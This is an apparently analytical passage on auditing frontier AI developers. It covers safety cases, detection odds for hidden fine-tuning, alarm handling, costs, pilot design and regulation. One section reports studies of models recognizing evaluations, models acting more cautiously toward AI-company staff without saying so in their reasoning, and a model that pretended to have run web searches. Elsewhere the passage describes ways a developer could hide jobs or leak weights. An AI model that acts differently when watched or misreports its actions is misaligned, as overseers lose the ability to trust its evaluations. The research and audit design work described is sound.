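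Their broader objection is that most safety cases for frontier AI defend the release of a finished model. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its development, not only on passing tests. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a formality to approve what managers have already decided. AAL-4 auditors should find this easier to avoid, because they would watch the developer train the model and could see how the developer responded to each warning sign.

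In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety cases written with AI may read well even if nobody at the company understands them. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, and challenge and revise the reasoning. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested any real decision-makers. Auditors may need a similar test if they sign opinions based on a billion log entries that an AI system has read for them.

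*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that researchers develop an "organizational safety and security case", which would cover a whole company by combining evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance (how people there make and review decisions). The paper gives no example of such a case and describes its own assurance levels as an early step toward one.

For the invented developer, the main claim might be that its risks stay within limits that two governments have agreed on. Each of the four categories of risk would have its own branch, and the four claims that auditors check would support parts of these branches. The claim that the weights are still on site belongs under information security, but it also matters for misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without its filters. Separate safety cases for each model could easily leave out connections like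 this.

It's unclear how auditors would combine their findings on different categories of risk into one verdict. They might have strong evidence that theft is unlikely but very little evidence about emotional dependence on the chatbot. A single grade for the company would hide that difference, so the auditors would probably have to report on each category separately.

### A short case for one claim

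Suppose the auditors want to show that the developer did no prohibited fine-tuning in June. They first make the claim more precise: nobody fine-tuned the main model, or any copy of it, on instructions for making biological weapons. They could then argue in five steps.

| Step | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No copy of the model had left the three sites by the end of June | Records of access to the weights; network taps; bounties | Nobody carried out a drive, even before monitoring began |
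| 2. The auditors know about every accelerator at the sites | Inventory; delivery records; inspections | Inspectors would notice a hidden room or server |
| 3. The logs include every job those accelerators ran | Witnessed logs; regular reports from each server; network taps | Nobody used a stolen key or an altered tap to hide a job |
| 4. The log entries are true | Recomputation of a random sample; chip reports | False entries are common enough for the sample to include one |
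| 5. No logged job trained the model on prohibited material | Hashes of the training data; a search of the data | The search recognizes the material even in disguise |

Each step rules out one way the claim could be false. If the model never left the site, any fine-tuning happened there. If the auditors know every accelerator on site and every job those accelerators ran, the fine-tuning must be in the logs. If the log entries are true and none involves prohibited material, there was no prohibited fine-tuning.

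The fourth step is weak against a cheat who falsifies a single entry. Auditors could rerun every job the developer logged as fine-tuning, since most are small, but a cheat would log the forbidden job as something else, such as answering customers' questions.

Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers also set out reasons to doubt the claim, called defeaters. One defeater might be that a technician started some servers from an unlogged drive. The auditors can answer it by showing that no server missed a regular report in June and that the network taps agree with those reports. They may be unable to rule out that someone took away a copy of the weights before monitoring began, so their report should keep this as an open doubt.

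An argument with several steps is less certain than any one of them. If the auditors are 95 percent confident in each of the five steps, and errors in different steps are unrelated, they can be only 77 percent confident in the conclusion (0.95⁵). To reach 95 percent overall, they need about 99 percent confidence in each step.

### Checks that fail together

Auditors can strengthen a step by using several checks. Suppose a forbidden fine-tuning job has a 50 percent chance of showing up when they compare chip reports with the logs, a 60 percent chance of showing up in the network taps, and a 30 percent chance of exposure through interviews and bounties. If the checks are independent, the chance that the job escapes all three is

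0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14,

so the auditors catch 86 percent of such jobs.

But the chip reports and the tap records might go to the same computer for analysis. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone has tampered with that computer so that neither check works, the auditors have only the interviews and bounties to rely on in those cases. The overall chance of detection becomes

0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.748,

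or about 75 percent. The shared computer has raised the chance of escape from 14 to 25 percent. To make up for it, the auditors would need a fourth independent check with a 44 percent chance of detection. Buying a second computer would probably be easier.

This is why *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies. Two independent teams that each catch 86 percent of violations would together catch 98 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that both rely on a tool that hides the violation, the figure falls to 88 percent. A third team using the same tool would raise it to just under 90 percent, and adding more teams could not bring it above 90.

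Audit teams might all use the same tool, such as a network tap from one supplier or an AI model that reads logs. They can also depend on the same company for money or access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. METR says it takes no other payment from them. NPR also found that the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with the company to promote its AI tools.

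Personal ties can have the same effect. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He warns that auditors who get a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Two audit teams could therefore both soften the same finding, even if their equipment is completely separate.

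What a reader should conclude from a clean result also depends on how likely they thought cheating was before the audit. Suppose the audit would catch 75 percent of cheating and finds nothing. A domestic regulator who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the developer was cheating should lower that estimate to about 3 percent. A rival government that started at 50 percent should still put the chance at 20 percent. The auditors should therefore report the audit's chance of detecting cheating and let each reader judge how likely the developer is to be innocent.

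### Telling a malfunction from a violation

Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Suppose the auditors run ten million automatic checks a day and one in a million gives a false alarm. They will get ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the developer commits one violation a year and it sets off one alarm, the auditors have to find that alarm among thousands of false ones that look similar.

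Cankaya points out that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every technical fault as cheating. The procedure he wants them to agree on would demand more disclosure at each stage and always end by identifying either an error or a deliberate act. He leaves the details open. A simple version might have four stages:

1. The auditors repeat the check on different equipment, using the data that the developer committed to at the time.
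2. If the mismatch remains, the developer opens the related records in the sealed environment and has 24 hours to explain it.
3. If the explanation doesn't hold up, both sides remove the server and test it together. The auditors also interview the people who worked on it.
4. By a fixed date, a panel that both sides chose in advance decides whether the cause was a fault or a violation, or records the alarm as unresolved.

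The repeated check has to use the original data, because someone cheating could restore the approved program before a new test. If repeating the check clears 90 percent of the alarms, 365 a year remain. If the next two stages explain 99 percent of those, the panel has about four unresolved alarms a year.

Patterns in the alarms can help investigators. With 70 false alarms a week spread randomly over 12,500 servers, three would fall on the same server in one week only about once in 55 years. Three alarms on one server in a week therefore suggest a specific cause. It could as easily be faulty memory as a hidden job, and the joint test should show which.

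Unresolved alarms weaken deterrence because a developer can be detected without being punished. In the earlier example, a cheat stood to gain $1 billion and to lose $20 billion if exposed. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $2 billion, so cheating is unprofitable. If the cheat can pass off 60 percent of real alarms as malfunctions, the chance of punishment falls to 4 percent and the expected loss to $800 million. That is less than the $1 billion gain, so cheating becomes profitable even though the instruments work as well as before.

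The two governments could limit this by agreeing on consequences that don't require proof of guilt. For example, the developer might have to shut down part of a site after its tenth unresolved alarm in a year. An honest developer that averages four such alarms a year would reach ten in fewer than 1 percent of years. A dishonest one could still hide a few violations among its alarms without reaching ten.

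### Whether the verified model is dangerous

Chip reports, logs and recomputation can show which model ran, where it ran and what data the developer trained it on, but not whether the model would deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. For that, auditors rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer uses exactly the model that passed its evaluations, but if the evaluations were poor, that model could still be dangerous.

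In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well evaluations predict a model's behavior in use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next answer, and counted several kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, they compared these estimates with its actual behavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

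When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's older evaluations use prompts that had caused trouble before and cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Within that category, the simulation was right about such changes 92 percent of the time and the older evaluations 54 percent. The estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

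The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also no better than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, though they did better where the rates changed substantially.

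A simulation of this kind can easily miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it. Williams and colleagues say that developers still need other tests for such failures.

Those other tests have a different weakness, which is that models can often recognize them. When OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to the share for real ones.

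Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found the same ability in 12 models from several companies. The models had to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of ordinary use, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues conclude that a safety case based on a test the model can recognize has to allow that the model may behave differently in use.

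They asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model notices a test unprompted or changes its behavior because of it. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

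Models may also change their answers depending on who they think is asking. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies, though the effect was small on average. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person, which makes the behavior harder to spot.

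A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. This doesn't show that today's models are hiding dangerous plans. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals.

AAL-4 access could improve the evaluations. Outside researchers mostly lack recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public collection called WildChat. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data. Auditors with access to records of real traffic could run the more accurate evaluation themselves, inside a sealed environment. They would still need to test situations that haven't occurred yet because, as Steinhardt told Krywko, sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate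 new problems.

### Wording the opinion

*Frontier AI Auditing* wants every audit report to state its scope, including anything the auditors left out and why, as well as the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The report should also recommend how to fix any problems. For the claim about fine-tuning, an honest opinion might read:

> We found no evidence that anyone fine-tuned the developer's main model on the listed biological material in June. We estimate that our checks had a 75 percent chance of detecting one such job of 10²² operations at Sites A, B and C. We could not rule out smaller jobs, or fine-tuning of a copy that left the sites before monitoring began. We have not assessed in this opinion whether the model is safe.

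This is less impressive than the paper's sample finding that chip reports and logs "confirm compliance", but a reader can see from it how large a violation the auditors might have missed and how likely they were to miss it. The 75 percent figure should come from the trials described earlier, in which skilled teams try to hide such jobs.

The paper doesn't specify what chance of detection would justify the words "very high assurance", but few people would apply them to a 75 percent chance. The same auditors might be 99 percent sure of catching an undeclared training run above the threshold. The paper gives each audit a single assurance level, but a separate level for each claim would be more informative when the evidence for different claims is so uneven.

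The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditors had confirmed was fair. The developer may want to remove more than the auditors think necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the company would keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A public summary should at least keep the chances of detection and the list of exclusions, because readers can't interpret the conclusion without them.

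### What to infer from refused access

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should count the refusal against the company. The paper cites two financial auditing standards as precedents, ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, but these are more cautious. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence normally issues a qualified opinion, which names the gap, or declines to give an opinion if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, and neither response is a finding that the company did something wrong.

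A developer's refusal to open files to auditors is weaker evidence of wrongdoing if honest companies often refuse too. Suppose the auditors think there is a 5 percent chance that the developer is hiding something in a set of files. If 60 percent of companies with something to hide would refuse to open the files, and 10 percent of honest companies would also refuse because they have trade secrets to protect, a refusal raises the chance to 24 percent, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

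The auditors could then offer to examine the files in a sealed environment that releases only a yes or no. If only 1 percent of honest companies would refuse this offer, and cheats refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the chance that the company is cheating to 76 percent. Better protection for the developer's secrets makes a refusal more suspicious. Cheats may respond by refusing less often, but then they have to let the auditors check the files.

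Access can also be incomplete without an outright refusal. According to NPR, the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed that it was short of time. An AAL-4 team should do the same, and should lower its stated chance of detection if it had to skip checks.

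### When an opinion lapses

An opinion that a company is safe to rely on can go out of date within hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification", in which the auditors list the conditions behind an opinion, such as the model version and the safety settings, and flag or downgrade the opinion when one of them changes materially. Automatic monitors would watch the settings. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a review, and the auditors would re-examine matters that change more slowly, such as the company's safety culture, once or twice a year.

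According to the paper, there is no consensus on which changes are big enough to cancel an audit opinion. A developer that adjusts its model daily would never have a valid opinion if every update cancelled it, but if only new models counted, the developer could weaken a filter and keep the opinion. The auditors could agree on limits in advance. For example, the opinion might remain valid after a software update if the new version refuses at least 99 percent of a secret set of dangerous requests.

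Auditors may have to revise an opinion about a past period if they learn that a tool they relied on was faulty. Suppose they concluded that no one did forbidden fine-tuning in June. If researchers announce in October that attackers can steal the keys the chips used to sign their reports, the auditors may have to withdraw or weaken that opinion, even if nothing at the company has changed. The developer's new model in July would not affect it, because the opinion is only about June. Auditors should therefore keep the evidence, record which conclusions depend on which tools, and recalculate the chance of detection when they learn that a tool is faulty.

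## Planning a pilot: cost, readiness and demand

No auditor could sign an AAL-4 opinion today, because several of the tools it requires exist only as designs or laboratory prototypes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) estimated that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 would be by early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Its estimates for the upper levels were much less certain. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only "if significant investments begin soon".

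### What a full audit would cost

The same paper gives cost estimates, which it describes as loose and very uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. Automation might reduce these costs, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power for their checks.

Several million dollars looks too low for AAL-4. The table shows the cost of a year of checks at the invented developer, using figures from earlier sections where possible. The staff numbers, salaries and microscope price are round guesses.

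| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed chips | 300 accelerators at $30,000 | $9.0 million |
| Imaging laboratory | 30 microscopes at $1 million, each lasting five years | $6.0 million |
| Recomputed training | 30 of the 1,000 segments in one large run | $4.0 million |
| Memory wipes | 43 minutes a week on every server, at $2 per accelerator-hour | $7.5 million |
| Sealed environments | Three racks at each site, 72 accelerators per rack, lasting five years | $3.9 million |
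| Guards | 90 people at $100,000 | $9.0 million |
| Auditors and engineers | 40 people at $300,000 | $12.0 million |
| Total | | $51.4 million |

The paper's figure may cover only the auditors' work. Even then, at these salaries, $5 million would pay for about 17 people, who would have to be split among several independent teams.

Some of the costs in the table could be much higher. To catch 100 altered chips instead of 1,000, the auditors would have to destroy $89 million worth of accelerators. The assumed rent of $2 an hour may also be too low. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a year's on-demand rent for one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks is more than the cost of buying the rack and running it for a year. If an accelerator costs $30,000, that implies a rent of at least $3.40 an hour, which would add about $8 million to the total.

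For the invented developer, Cankaya's limit of 10 percent of the hardware's cost is $300 million, and his ideal of 1 percent is $30 million. The sealed environments would use about $19 million of the $30 million, leaving $11 million for network taps and gateways. If each group of 250 accelerators needed its own gateway, the developer would need 400 gateways and could spend about $26,000 on each. That may be enough, but nobody has built the hardwired version, so its price is unknown.

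The 1 percent target therefore looks possible for the equipment alone, but five years of everything in the table would cost $257 million, or 8.6 percent of the hardware's price. Most of that would go on people, destroyed chips and lost computing time.

### Where the readiness estimates disagree

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or production system exists, though it may not withstand a determined cheat. The table compares these ratings with other published estimates, some of which predate 2026.

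| Component | Estimates from 2024 and 2025 | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Scher and Thiergart: possible immediately, given access | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: currently deployable |
| Recognizing training from power use and similar readings | Scher and Thiergart: probably difficult against a state | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: deployable where the owner cooperates, near-term against evasion |
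| Network taps | Baker and colleagues: very difficult beside individual chips | Cankaya and colleagues: a few months for a demonstration at the edge of a cluster |
| Confidential computing | Scher and Thiergart: simple versions soon, perhaps not secure against states | *AViD Workshop 2026*: typically unsuitable for the largest models |
| Guarantee processors | Scher and Thiergart: one version in under two years | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: requires research and development |
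| Cryptographic proof of training | | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: among the least mature; *Frontier AI Auditing*: an example of AAL-3 evidence, possibly ready in early 2027 |

Some of these differences come from assuming different opponents. For example, researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Even with an honest owner, the software would misjudge about 50 jobs a day if the developer ran 1,000.

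The estimates for taps differ because a tap at the edge of a cluster is much easier to install than one beside each chip.

The papers' disagreement about proof of training is harder to reconcile. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists such proof as an example of the evidence auditors would have at AAL-3, while the other paper places it among the least mature mechanisms. Until such proofs are practical, auditors would have to recompute samples of the training.

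Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4. Security features built into new accelerators may not be common until the early 2030s, so an audit in 2027 would have to rely on existing chips, added taps and many inspectors. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about this approach because more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but they also wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

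### A first pilot

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the companies closest to the state of the art try AAL-3 first and AAL-4 later. The pilots should test both procedures that already work and newer technology, and record what fails. A sensible first pilot would cover much less than a whole company.

The invented developer could set aside eight servers at Site B, with 64 accelerators, and ask auditors to check a single claim: the model in use is the one that evaluators tested, with its safeguards on. This is a good claim to start with because attestation and recomputation both provide direct evidence for it, and the developer also wants to know if an insider has changed the model. The work could proceed in this order:

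1. The developer and auditors publish the exact claim and the largest violation they are prepared to miss. For example, they might aim to detect an unapproved model that produces one answer in 1,000.
2. Engineers install a tap and gateway on the cluster's outside connection, switch on attestation, and start a log that outside witnesses sign.
3. Everyone follows the rules for a month while the auditors count false alarms.
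4. An outside team tries to defeat the checks. It gets physical access to the servers, since a dishonest owner would have it.
5. The team publishes the detection rate for each method it tried, including the methods that worked.
6. Engineers fix the flaws, and a different team tries again.

The month of honest operation would produce few hardware faults to learn from. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's figures that one unexpected failure occurs every 50,000 accelerator-hours, or about one every 33 days for this cluster. The engineers would have to cause extra faults deliberately.

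The first round should use a public model and invented conversations, so that a successful attack leaks nothing valuable. The developer could move to a confidential model once the attackers stop finding easy attacks.

A year of this might cost about $5 million, assuming $1.1 million for accelerator time, $1.8 million for six engineers, $1.5 million for five attackers and $0.5 million for equipment. Cankaya and colleagues suggest an even smaller demonstration with one inference server, one gateway and one server to check the results, and expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

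The chip laboratory could practice separately, at very little cost, on accelerators that have failed in ordinary use. Failed chips wouldn't be a random sample, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the rest of the data center. But the laboratory would learn how long imaging a leading accelerator takes and how many false alarms it produces.

### What can start now and what has to wait

The developer could begin several other steps without new research. It could list its chips, put seals on its servers, publish log roots for outside witnesses to sign, and offer a bounty for reports of undeclared computing. Auditors could conduct surprise visits and interviews, and recompute samples of the model's answers.

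The gateway needs more engineering. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable network switch to build a similar device for fast connections, but Cankaya wants a hardwired version for a treaty.

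Auditors could sample the traffic between accelerators without replacing the network if splitters work on the fastest links inside a cluster, which send 53 to 112 billion signals per second. A splitter taps a fiber by diverting some of its light, and these links may not work reliably with what is left. Amodo is studying whether they do.

Exact recomputation also matters more as the system grows. If auditors have to tolerate small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest developer could hide about 0.1 bits of stolen data in each token of an answer. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 20 megabits per second, enough to send out the two-terabyte model in about nine days. This is a worst case in which the developer controls every answer and nothing else limits the traffic, but it is a good target for the pilot's attackers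 to aim for.

### Existing prototypes and funding

The closest thing to this pilot may be a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes racks of H100 servers that Lucid has fitted with verification equipment. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, decides what to test, and publishes the results, including negative ones. Amodo is running its own pilot of taps and recomputation. Both companies build verification tools and have an interest in showing that the field is making progress.

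Anthropic says its prototype for checking its own answers runs on its production service. OpenMined's first pilot used only a small public model, and its 2026 pilots used a commercial Google model. The models' owners cooperated each time, so these trials don't show how well the checks would work against an owner determined to cheat. None of these projects is an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit of a company.

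Funders were offering early support in mid-2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists quick research grants from the workshop's organizers and an incubator run by the funder Coefficient Giving for people who want to start or join organizations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, was offering $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding money and a team. RAND, Amodo and Lucid were hiring people to build prototypes. This support can produce components and train engineers, but a full audit on the scale priced above would need tens of millions of dollars a year.

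### What laws and pledges require

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. As Desai describes the accord, a developer could satisfy it with a short, narrow test by a firm that had helped design the developer's controls.

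California has started to regulate AI evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether developers of the most powerful systems should have evaluators embedded in their companies. These measures could produce the qualified auditors that AAL-4 would need, but they don't call for attested chips or tapped cables.

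The heads of leading AI companies have also promised to let independent auditors evaluate their models. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside the companies would come closer to the upper assurance levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes embedded auditors as a way to monitor a company continuously without new technology, and notes that American regulators already use them at nuclear plants and the most important financial institutions. An embedded auditor might hear a manager propose switching off a filter. But without independent checks on the hardware and logs, the auditor would still depend on records the company controls.

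*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies to report their own computing, and that none has an independent technical way to verify the reports. These figures matter under the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same number as the invented developer's declaration threshold. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law, but testing a model is only part of an AAL-4 audit.

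### Who might demand more

A government could require a high level of assurance when it buys AI for defense or health care. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends including audits in public procurement, with stricter requirements for uses like these. A defense ministry might start by requiring verification of the claim in the pilot, because it would want to know that the model it is using is the one it tested. Such requirements wouldn't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government.

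Insurers seem less likely to pay for AAL-4. According to the paper, insurance will probably work best for the ordinary risks of using AI systems, for which a cheaper audit might be enough, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

An agreement between the United States and China would create the clearest demand for AAL-4 audits, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Cankaya argues that the rules governments discuss will largely depend on what they can verify. If so, a successful pilot could help make an agreement possible, and it would be a mistake to wait for a treaty before funding the pilot.

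Some developers appear to want this research too. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo also wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most to them, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

The developer shouldn't choose and pay the auditors directly, whoever demands the audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about losing access if they are too critical. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. *Frontier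 AI Auditing* similarly requires someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits.

### Objections to attempting AAL-4

The cost would be hardest on small developers. At the assumed price, 5,000 accelerators would be worth about $150 million. If a company that size needed the same 40 auditors and engineers, their salaries alone would equal 8 percent of that every year. The invented developer could afford its $51 million more easily, since that is about 3 percent of what its accelerators would earn at $2 an hour each. Small developers could share a laboratory and auditors, but it would make more sense to reserve AAL-4 for the few companies whose systems pose the greatest risks.

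A developer could also object that the audit makes its model's weights easier to steal, because every tap, visitor and sealed computer is another possible route to them. Cankaya accepts that verification equipment must not add a significant risk of exposure, but his safeguards have not been tested as a complete system. A developer therefore has good reason to keep its best model away from the equipment for now, which is another reason to start with a public model.

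The strongest objection, and the one I would expect from working auditors, is that basic audits need the money more. At the paper's prices, the $5 million for a pilot would pay for eight to 16 AAL-1 audits, and the money for a year of the full AAL-4 audit would pay for at least 85. Evaluators also still have trouble with the basics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, because tests often fail to measure what assessors intend.

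A small pilot is still worth the money. Hardware and security engineers would do much of the work, and they aren't the people short-staffed evaluation teams need most. A reliable way to identify the model in use would also improve AAL-2 audits. Spending $51 million a year on one company is much harder to justify while others have had no serious outside audit. Making AAL-4 compulsory too early could also backfire. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement.

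The last objection is that governments could use the equipment to control people. In Cankaya's design, the developer keeps the recorded traffic, including customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement requires. The computers that screen this traffic are programmable so that the parties can add new rules without new hardware. A government that began by looking for weapons research could later search both old and new conversations for political dissent.

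The design's safeguards protect the developer and the auditors from each other, but they do less to protect a customer if both sides agree to search the customer's conversations. The parties could publish every screening rule, require a third party's approval for changes, and delete conversations after a fixed period. However, deletion would prevent auditors from rechecking old records after discovering a new way to cheat. A pilot that checks only which model is running could avoid most of this problem, since it can use invented conversations and doesn't require judging what anyone says.
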